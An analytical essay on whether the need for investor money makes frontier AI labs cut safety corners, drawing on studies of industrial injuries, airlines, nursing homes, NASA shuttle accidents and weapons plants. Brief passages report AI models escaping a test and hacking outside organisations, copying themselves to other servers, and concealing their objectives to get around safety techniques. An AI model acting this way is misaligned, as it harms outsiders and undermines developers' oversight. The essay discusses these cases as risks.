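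Investors can know about a danger and fund the company anyway. They bought Anthropic's shares even though its prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the section contained little about risks to anyone but investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover those.

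Some buyers may have thought the warnings exaggerated, but even those who believed them would have had little financial reason to pay less for the shares. If everyone dies, money in the bank will be worth no more than shares in Anthropic, so a selfish investor can ignore that outcome and value the shares based on what happens if people survive.

Managers may turn down a training run that investors would pay for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes it as having to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI. The founders' special shares would also protect them from shareholders who objected to turning down a run. Weak shareholder control can therefore make a lab safer or more dangerous, depending on what its founders want.

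### When danger lowers returns

Investors have a reason to avoid dangerous runs if the danger costs the lab money. This could happen if customers leave, a regulator intervenes, courts award damages or insurers charge more.

Customers mostly punish accidents that happen to them. Banks have little use for a chatbot that invents facts, so labs compete to fix that problem. Trout contrasts these accidents with ones that hurt outsiders, as when a model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits crimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought the model at that point, and preventing such a rare accident probably won't win a lab many sales.

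A regulator can lower expected returns before anyone is hurt. Suppose there is an even chance that the regulator will block the sale of the model from the profitable, dangerous run. The run's expected revenue falls from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, which is less than the run costs, so investors refuse to fund it. This works even if the lab could never pay for the harm, but the regulator has to be able to recognise a dangerous model.

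Legal liability means that the lab must pay for the harm it causes. If it had to pay for all of that harm, which averages $20 billion, the profitable but dangerous run would lose $15 billion and no one would fund it. However, shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to cover the company's debts. Jensen and Meckling point out that without limited liability, each shareholder would have to track the company's debts and how much the other shareholders could pay. They add that limited liability shifts the risk to creditors, who charge higher interest in return. Accident victims also bear some of this risk, but they never agreed to it and no one pays them for bearing it.

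Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people have less incentive to be careful when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. In the same way, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment proof. Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that a legal cap on damages creates the same problem.

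Limited liability matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a lab is worth $200 billion, including its future profits, and the $20 billion of expected harm comes from a 40 percent chance of a $50 billion disaster. The lab could pay for the damage, so its shareholders expect to lose the full $20 billion and refuse to fund the run. If the harm instead comes from a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is still $20 billion, but the shareholders can lose at most $200 billion, so their expected loss is $2 billion. They still expect to gain $3 billion from the run after that loss, so they fund it.

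A more valuable lab has more to lose. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion. A year later Anthropic raised $80 billion in one share sale. If a lab is worth $2 trillion, a training run with a 1 percent chance of wiping out that value costs its shareholders an expected $20 billion, which is enough to make them refuse it. But they might still fund the run if they thought skipping it would let a rival overtake the lab, because a 5 percent fall in the lab's value would cost them $100 billion.

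Insurance could turn the small chance of an enormous loss into a regular premium that a lab could reduce by being careful. But a company that could not pay for a disaster anyway has less reason to insure against it. In an example from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the injurer would otherwise not pay for. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which according to Shavell tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful if insurers cannot.

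Commercial insurance is also small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. A fair premium for that cover against a 1 percent risk would be $200 million, which would hardly affect a run that makes $5 billion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found that most insurers cover AI risks under older policies without pricing them, and that some have begun to exclude them. For catastrophes, they suggest options including a mutual insurer for AI developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens, and government backstops. A backstop could help compensate victims, but if the lab did not have to pay for it, its investors would have even less reason to worry.

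### When investors are optimistic

Investors act on expectations that may be wrong. If they expect an unprofitable run to bring in $12 billion instead of $6 billion, they will fund it, whether or not it is dangerous. In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, when lenders have more money but still ration credit, more applicants get loans at the same interest rate. Borrowing can therefore grow quickly without a rise in the interest rate to slow it.

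Rising share prices also make money easier to raise. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. That same month, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its rivals agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. Its value had still briefly doubled by November, so selling the same stake would have paid for about twice as much compute.

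A lab can still face pressure to increase revenue when investors are optimistic. In 2025, by Trout's figures, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and Elon Musk's xAI at about 800 times. Such prices make sense only if sales grow enormously, so a lab that can raise money easily may still have to show very fast growth to keep raising it.

Investors slow scaling when they lose confidence that it will be profitable, which may not be when scaling is most dangerous. A model that can break into computer systems as skillfully as an expert is a serious danger, but it is also evidence of how much skilled work AI could do. If investors focus mainly on this commercial potential, they will offer the lab more money just when it has the most reason to slow down.

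## Does the need for money make developers cut corners on safety?

The relief argument assumes that private labs cut safety work because they need money. A direct test would compare accident counts across many labs, some short of money and some not. There are too few frontier labs for that, and the accidents that matter most have not happened. But economists have run similar tests on factories, airlines and nursing homes, where injuries are frequent enough to measure.

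### Debt and injuries at work

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a large sample of workplaces about how many people were injured there. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched the survey data for 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces, which covered 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies. The workplaces averaged about four injuries a year for every hundred workers.

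Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between companies), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, or about 23 more for every 10,000 workers. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Companies with large debts might do more dangerous work, since heavy machinery injures people and also makes good collateral for a loan, so they compared each workplace with itself in other years and allowed for changes that affected its whole industry or state. Injuries were unrelated to debt the company took on later, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

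The results for cash were less clear. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the difference vanished when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 credit markets froze just as some companies had large loans to repay. Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130 before falling again, which changed how much oil producers could spend on their other businesses. In general, injuries fell when cash came in and rose when it ran short, especially at companies with heavy debts. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that increasing cash flow by one standard deviation would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 percent.

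None of these tests is conclusive alone. The oil test involved only 19 oil-producing companies. But a different explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events, and Cohn and Wardlaw think that unlikely.

They also explain why safety might be an early target for cuts. Better equipment and training pay for themselves slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, so a company short of cash may turn down improvements that would eventually save it money. Serious accidents are rare, so managers find it hard to show investors what the spending achieved. They face much the same difficulty in justifying tests of an AI model for dangers that have not yet materialised.

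However, companies that are not short of cash make such cuts too. One of Cohn and Wardlaw's examples is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world at the time.

An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it measured safety by the violations inspectors found rather than by injuries. A company could save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

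Lenders may also press directly for cost cuts. When a borrower breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders usually gain more say over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that the resulting pressure makes work more dangerous for employees.

### Airlines and their profit targets

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether more accidents followed a year of poor profits. An operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents per flight the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the idea that good managers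 explain both the higher profits and the fewer accidents.

Rose found the strongest link between profits and accidents among small airlines, and no clear link among the largest. One possible reason is that large airlines can raise money more easily when they need it. Another is that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, supervises them more closely. If that supervision explains the difference, then a regulator can protect safety from financial pressure without anyone taking over the companies.

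A later study by the management researcher Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's profitability and its goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. An airline just short of its goal might reach it by spending a little less on maintenance, but one far below could not. Madsen doubted that managers do this consciously.

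Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found a similar pattern in other industries. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that beat them comfortably or missed them, according to the public-health blog The Pump Handle.

These two studies suggest that the pressure to hit a target can matter more than a shortage of money. Anthropic is now publicly traded and will face such targets every quarter. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz called even that "not good growth". Such a lab may be tempted to release a model a few weeks early even though it has plenty of cash.

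### Defective products

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* that companies with heavy debts, or a high chance of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe product recalls. So did companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began. This resembles Cohn and Wardlaw's test, but the people at risk are customers.

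In a preliminary draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) compared companies behind 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods with others in the same industries. Recalls were less common at companies where institutions that hold large stakes for a long time owned more of the shares. If patient shareholders make companies more careful, a lab might get some of the benefit that proponents of the relief argument expect from public ownership by choosing its investors well. Recalls are an imperfect measure, though, because a company that looks hard for defects and admits them will also have more recalls.

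Debt may reduce product failures if lenders cannot enforce it. Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, found that American manufacturers with more debt had more product failures, whereas Chinese manufacturers with more debt had fewer. They argue that American lenders can make a default costly, so companies in trouble cut investment. In China, where they describe enforcement as nearly ineffective, indebted companies invest more and their products improve.

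A company that does not have to fear its creditors nearly has a soft budget constraint. The Chinese result therefore supports the relief argument more directly than the other studies do, and it fits Kornai's observation that such companies want to invest without limit. But China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how often companies discover and report defects, so the contrast may have little to do with debt.

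### Two results from private equity

Private-equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. If the need for money makes companies careless, such buyouts should be dangerous, because they leave a company with more debt and owners who want a high return.

The need for money seems to have made nursing homes cut corners on safety. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes in that period. Deaths rose by only about 2 percent in a simple comparison before and after the buyouts, but the homes took in healthier patients afterwards, which would hide some of the harm.

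To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live, so two similar patients may end up in homes with different owners only because of their addresses. In this comparison, going to a home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or the following 90 days by 11 percent, or roughly one or two additional deaths per hundred patients.

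The homes cut the hours of frontline nursing assistants by 3 percent, while their interest payments more than tripled. The decline in quality was concentrated in homes with large financial liabilities and in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. Public money therefore did not protect patients from owners who wanted a profit.

Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw reached nearly the opposite result for workplace injuries. They found that injury rates fell significantly after private-equity firms bought companies, and argued that taking a company off the stock market relieves its managers of pressure for short-term results. Their finding fits the studies of profit targets better than those of debt.

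The two results may differ because of who notices the harm. When workers are injured, their employer loses working time and may have to pay higher wages, so a private-equity owner that wants to sell the company at a good price has a reason to prevent injuries. Nursing-home patients often cannot judge their care, and Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that families hardly respond to published quality ratings. Harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders, who have even less influence on a lab's sales than patients have on a nursing home's.

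### More work when prices are high

A company may also take risks because it sees a chance to earn a lot, whether or not it needs the money. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated this motive from the need for money by studying US metal mines. World metal prices change for reasons unrelated to safety at any particular mine. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, even though the mine had more money, because an hour spent on safety now meant giving up more valuable ore. When a mine received more cash without a rise in the price of its metal, injuries fell.

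A shortage of money therefore made mines more dangerous, but the chance to make more money had the larger effect. Frontier labs in late 2026 look more like mines in a boom than mines short of cash. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 percent, then at third-quarter revenue, releasing the model a month late would cost the company about $560 million in sales. It would lose this sum no matter how much cash it had.

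### From common accidents to rare catastrophes

In the studies of injuries and airlines, the effects of money are mostly moderate, between 5 and 12 percent for a typical change in a company's finances. These figures should not be applied directly to AI catastrophes, because they come from differences between private companies that all need revenue. None of the studies compares such companies with an organisation that needs no revenue.

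Rare accidents are also hard to study, even in an industry with good records. Rose's data covered nearly a thousand airline accidents but only about 120 fatal ones. The estimated effect of profits was larger for fatal accidents than for all accidents, but much less precise. Detecting a 10 percent difference in risk between two groups of companies usually takes well over a thousand accidents, so researchers can't expect to measure the effect of money on AI catastrophes this way.

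The reason for these cuts probably applies to AI labs too. Companies cut spending on work whose benefits come late and are hard to prove, and preventing a catastrophe is an extreme case of such work. A factory that neglects training will soon have more injuries and may correct the mistake, but a lab could neglect its security for years without any visible result, and after a catastrophe it might be too late to learn from it.

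Suppose each of a lab's training runs carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, and the lab's need for money raises that to 1.1 percent. A state lab without that need would face nearly double the overall risk if it carried out twice as many runs. The relief argument would hold in this case only if the need for money at least doubled the danger of each run, a far larger effect than any of these studies found for common accidents.

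### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Several labs weakened their safety practices or promises in 2025 and 2026. In most of these cases, the labs or their staff blamed rivals and did not mention a lack of money, so the cases support the relief argument less than they first seem to.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for some earlier ones. Some of the testers blamed the pressure to release models before competitors did. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could shorten testing without making it worse, but outside experts would still need time to think of new ways to misuse a model.

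OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. But it was still losing billions of dollars a year and would have to raise more, so the testers' explanation and a financial one could both be true.

A few days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles models with dangerous abilities. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

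Anthropic had put a similar clause into the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to match safeguards to the abilities of its models. The company reasoned that its own model would add little to a danger a rival had already created. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

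Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company released a new version that dropped the firm commitment to pause alone and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In the new version, Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety work.

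Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month. Its October reserves would have covered its compute bill for more than five years at its second-quarter rate. That bill will grow as its contracts for new capacity begin. Even so, Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, and it said it refused to pause alone because its rivals would not pause.

Rivalry and the need for money are partly linked. Investors prefer to fund labs that are ahead, so an investor-funded lab that loses the race may also lose its funding. But the remedy depends on which motive is more fundamental. A lab that races because it needs money could stop if its funding were secure. If it races because it wants to be first, or fears what a less careful rival would do with the lead, secure funding would let it continue for longer.

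### What Anthropic told investors

The most detailed public evidence about how a lab balances money and safety is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document meant to sell the company's shares. On its cover, the company told investors that its duty as a public benefit corporation also covers people affected by its conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally elects the majority of the board. The founders' special share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

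These rules do not require anyone to spend a particular amount on safety. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he regards the Trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Axios expected some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to the public.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, the need to attract investors affected what Anthropic said about safety, though not necessarily what it did. A prospectus is poor evidence about conduct. Chakravorti points out that prospectuses go back to the railway manias and that their purpose has always been to protect investors. Lawyers include every risk that might lead to a lawsuit, while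 the company has a reason to leave out sacrifices that could worry buyers.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work. The company added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure the problem "may decline as a result".

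A lab in less of a hurry could have people check more of this work, but it would progress more slowly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as dependent on using AI to build better AI. The company seems to be accepting a risk it understands well, and it again cites competition as the reason.

Anthropic has also turned down money. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or decide against them.

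This refusal was expensive, and a lab desperate for revenue might have given in. It suggests that a company with other sources of money can hold out against a single large customer. But the refusal may have had more to do with Anthropic's founders than with its finances, since OpenAI and Google had other investors and customers too.

### Labs with rich parents

Some frontier labs do not have to persuade outside investors to fund them. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which develops its own models, both earn enough from advertising to pay for an AI lab that loses money. If the need to raise money were the main cause of carelessness, these labs should be safer than those that depend on outside investors.

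The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asks outside experts to grade AI developers on their safety practices. The table shows the overall grades that the best-known American labs received in the institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index.

| Lab | Main source of money in 2025 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | C+ |
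| Google DeepMind | Parent company | C |
| xAI | Investors | D |
| Meta | Parent company | D |

The labs with rich parent companies did no better. The two best grades went to labs that depended on investors, and Meta, which could easily have paid for more safety work, did as badly as xAI. No lab got more than a D for its preparations to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

Google has also cut a corner that people usually associate with start-ups, and a lack of money cannot explain it. The company made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, until some weeks later. Dozens of British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. Google replied that the first release had been experimental and that it was keeping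 its commitments.

Five labs are too few to establish much. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they reflect openness as well as careful work, and they do not measure accidents. The labs' founders also differ. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they might have run an even safer lab with an owner willing to wait for returns.

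A defender of the relief argument could also say that Google DeepMind and Meta are poor stand-ins for a state lab. Their parent companies do not need outside money for AI, but they have shareholders, sell products and worry about losing users to ChatGPT. Freeing a lab from fundraising is only part of what the relief argument proposes. The comparison leaves open whether a lab with no customers would be safer, but it weakens the claim that dependence on investors is the main problem.

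### Rewards for reliability

Needing money can also make a company more careful, because accidents are expensive. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with injury rates one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1 percent less. In the 2013 draft by Kini and colleagues, share prices fell by an average of 1.7 percent around a recall announcement, a loss of $286 million for the average company. Sales also declined over the following year or two. A lab that sells its models to banks and hospitals has similar reasons to prevent embarrassing failures, but a state lab without customers would not have those reasons.

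Rivals' shares also tended to fall slightly after a recall, probably because investors expected stricter rules for the whole industry. A serious accident at one AI lab could likewise cost the others a lot of money. Labs therefore share an interest in safety standards, but each would still prefer that its competitors pay for them.

These rewards depend on people noticing the failure and blaming the company for it. Investors react to a recall after the defect becomes public. They can hardly reward a lab for preventing a catastrophe, and most of them could not tell whether another month of testing had made one less likely.

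Anthropic's share sale gives some idea of how investors react to warning signs. In the months before the sale, the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked three organisations. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported that such incidents, along with a researcher's high-profile resignation, had added to public concern about catastrophic risks. Anthropic hoped at the time to raise up to $64.3 billion, and it eventually raised about a quarter more. Some investors may have seen the disclosure as a sign of honesty, and the shares might have sold for even more without the incidents. But the sale gave managers little evidence that investors would pay more for shares if the company spent another month securing its tests.

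## What pressures would remain in a lab that needs no revenue?

Companies that are short of money, or close to missing a profit target, seem to take less care. A state lab would be safer for that reason only if it escaped the need for money and no equally strong pressure replaced it. No government runs a frontier lab, so the best evidence comes from other dangerous work that the US government has paid for: submarines, rockets, the Space Shuttle and nuclear weapons.

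### What a patient funder can buy

A lab whose funder covers its overruns can budget for more staff, time and equipment than it needs when everything goes well. It could set chips aside for testing, hold back a model for six months after a worrying result, and pay for safety research that no customer would buy. If the government had merged the country's leading labs, no domestic rival could overtake the lab during that delay.

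Some government programmes have worked roughly like this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, describes how the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, checks Air Force rockets independently of their builders and launch teams. Its staff follow each rocket from design requirements to post-flight review and confirm in writing that it is ready for launch. According to the board, they face no cost or schedule pressure. Air Force rockets failed in 2.9 percent of launches, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The Air Force may have flown more proven models, which could explain some of the gap.

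The US Navy has an even better record. By 2003 it had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board found that SUBSAFE, a separate Navy programme to prevent submarines from flooding, was "relatively immune to budget pressures". Neither programme depended on sales, and both ran for decades during the Cold War, so a government can handle dangerous technology carefully even when it has a powerful rival.

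In explaining this success, the board stressed that the people who set the safety requirements, and who decide whether anyone may waive them, are not the people responsible for costs and deadlines. It did not credit generous funding. A lab on a fixed budget could separate these roles, and so could a private company. The Navy also learned from a disaster, founding SUBSAFE two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with everyone on board.

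### Challenger and the promised flight rate

NASA, the US space agency, had promised that the Space Shuttle would make space travel routine and cheap. Each flight would cost less if the Shuttle flew more often, so an early plan called for one flight a week. In 1985 NASA managed only nine flights and had trouble preparing for the 15 it had scheduled for 1986, but it was still projecting 24 a year by 1990.

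On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. A rubber seal in a booster rocket joint had failed, letting hot gas escape. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to the pressure to fly more often.

NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the seals were wearing in ways the design did not allow for. They failed to fix the joint and, as the Rogers Commission put it, came to treat it as "an acceptable flight risk". Flights were also too close together for anyone to learn much from them. NASA held its readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found worn seals on that previous shuttle's boosters.

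The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but their managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision never learned of the objection, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

NASA's budget was tight. Managers had asked for $285.3 million for the orbiters' spare parts and related supplies, and the agency cut this by $83.3 million. To get Challenger ready, workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles, which risked damaging both craft. Putting off $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 would have cost $32.8 million over the following two years. A soft budget would have paid for the parts, and probably for more astronaut training, which NASA was also cutting back. It might not have helped with the booster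 joint, because NASA could have stopped flying until it had a new design and chose not to.

The Challenger accident is an imperfect example of pressure without revenue, because NASA launched satellites for paying customers. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee blamed NASA's attempt to become something like a competitive business, and accepted that Congress and the White House had encouraged this by expecting reliable flights at internationally competitive prices. It also thought the underlying problem was several years of poor technical decisions, so schedule pressure is only part of the explanation.

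The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch that day. The pressure came from a schedule that officials had announced years earlier. A state AI lab could likewise rush out a model to meet an announced schedule, even if no minister ordered it to hurry.

NASA took 32 months to fly again, and a White House advisory committee later put the cost of recovering from the accident at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle.

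### Columbia and the space-station deadline

After the Challenger accident, President Reagan ended NASA's business of launching private satellites. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is therefore a better test than Challenger of what happens when a programme has no sales to protect.

By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House and Congress had effectively put NASA on probation. The agency set out to regain their trust by launching a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. If it missed that date, it risked losing political support for expanding the station. Managers thought the date realistic when they chose it. By late 2002, after technical problems had temporarily grounded the shuttles, meeting it would have taken ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day.

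The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA cut back some tests on International Space Station hardware and skipped or postponed others it had previously required. Seven flight controllers worked on Columbia's mission without current certification. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier known loss of foam from that part of the tank as an anomaly, but it put this one in a less serious category, and the deadline for finding the cause slipped until after Columbia's launch.

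In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided not to get them. The head of the mission management team mostly wanted to know how the strike would affect the next launch. Columbia broke up on its way home, and its crew of seven died.

Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure to meet the date. Their staff disagreed, and the board thought the evidence supported the staff. The board was more cautious about whether the deadline affected how managers handled the foam, writing only that it "may well have subtly influenced" them. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers might have made the same mistake even with plenty of time.

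The shuttle's budget was tighter than NASA's as a whole. Its purchasing power had fallen by about 40 percent in a decade, and its workforce had shrunk from about 30,000 to 17,500. One reason was that from 1994 the White House budget office made NASA cover the space station's overruns from its human spaceflight budget. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget, so the money came from the shuttle. A government might cover a new model's overruns in the same way, by cutting the lab's safety research.

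NASA had no investors, but it had to show Congress results before it could get money for the next stage, much like a start-up approaching a funding round. A state lab whose budget came up for a vote every year would still need money, contrary to the second premise of the relief argument. Guaranteed funding for several years would remove most of this pressure.

### Production orders at the weapons plants

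America's nuclear weapons factories are a closer parallel to a well-funded state lab. The government owned them, paid companies and universities to run them, and was their only customer. *Closing the Circle* (Gosling and Fehner, 1994), a draft Energy Department history, traces how these plants handled safety from the Second World War onwards.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, and its leaders were in a great hurry. They still made a serious effort to protect workers from radiation, partly because accidents would have deprived them of scarce people and materials. Radioactive waste threatened nobody in the short term, so they put off dealing with it. At Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium, the chemical company DuPont stored the most dangerous liquids in underground tanks until someone found a better solution.

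Outside experts who inspected the sites in 1947 found sloppy habits at the Los Alamos laboratory but were impressed by Hanford, where safety was "built into the plant to a degree rarely found in private industry". Their strongest criticism was of waste disposal, which they warned would create "the gravest of problems" if it continued in the same way. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, largely ignored them. It was competing with the Soviet Union, and over the next few years it built more reactors at Hanford while treating the waste mainly as a public relations problem.

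Four decades later the government was still putting production first. In June 1989 FBI agents searched Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. Its operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental charges and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Rockwell said it could not obey environmental law and still produce as much as the Energy Department ordered.

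A company facing prosecution had a strong motive to blame its customer, but some other evidence supports its account. Two analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the Senate that year that the department's long-term plan fully funded weapons production but covered less than half of the necessary clean-up. That spring the energy secretary, James Watkins, had said that reactors at another site would not restart until safety was "the coequal of production", which suggests it had not been before.

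The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991) reported evidence of contamination at most, if not all, of the weapons sites. The Energy Department planned to spend more than $30 billion on the problem between 1992 and 1996, and most observers expected the eventual cost to be far higher. *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995) gave an estimate of up to $1 trillion.

Money for production was ample, while money for dealing with waste was tight. It is harder to tell whether the production budget was also soft. The shortage of money for clean-up was a choice. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that private factories had left similar pollution, so government ownership may not have made the plants worse than private ones, but it did not make them clearly better.

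A state AI lab might give priority to dangers that would quickly hurt its own work. It would have good reason to stop spies from stealing its models and to fix faults that interrupt training. It could more easily put off studying whether its models might one day deceive their developers.

The profit motive may also return through contractors. Private companies ran Rocky Flats and built the shuttle's boosters. The House Committee on Science and Technology complained that NASA's contracts rewarded companies mainly for meeting cost and schedule targets and did too little to promote safety. A state lab that rented data centres or outsourced some research could pass deadline pressure on to its suppliers in the same way.

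### Would a single project race less?

A state AI lab might have to meet promised dates and production targets, and it would probably have a foreign rival. If its purpose were to win the race against China that the congressional commission called for, it might hurry even if its budget were completely secure.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, argues that having one Western AGI project instead of several might not reduce racing by much. The single project would have no Western competitors to beat, but teams inside it could still race each other. A government could also slow several private projects through regulation, without merging them.

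Government programmes do have rivalries of this kind. The shuttle and the space station competed for the same money, and the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in the early 1950s, which competed with Los Alamos to design warheads. Inside an AI lab, teams would probably compete for chips. If managers gave the most chips to whoever promised the earliest results, a team that asked for another month of tests would be at a disadvantage. A director could prevent this by reserving chips for safety tests, which is easier inside one organisation than between rival companies.

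Forethought also points out that competition can make developers safer. Rivals have a reason to find and expose faults in each other's systems. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. A merged project would lose these incentives, though they probably do little to prevent rare catastrophes.

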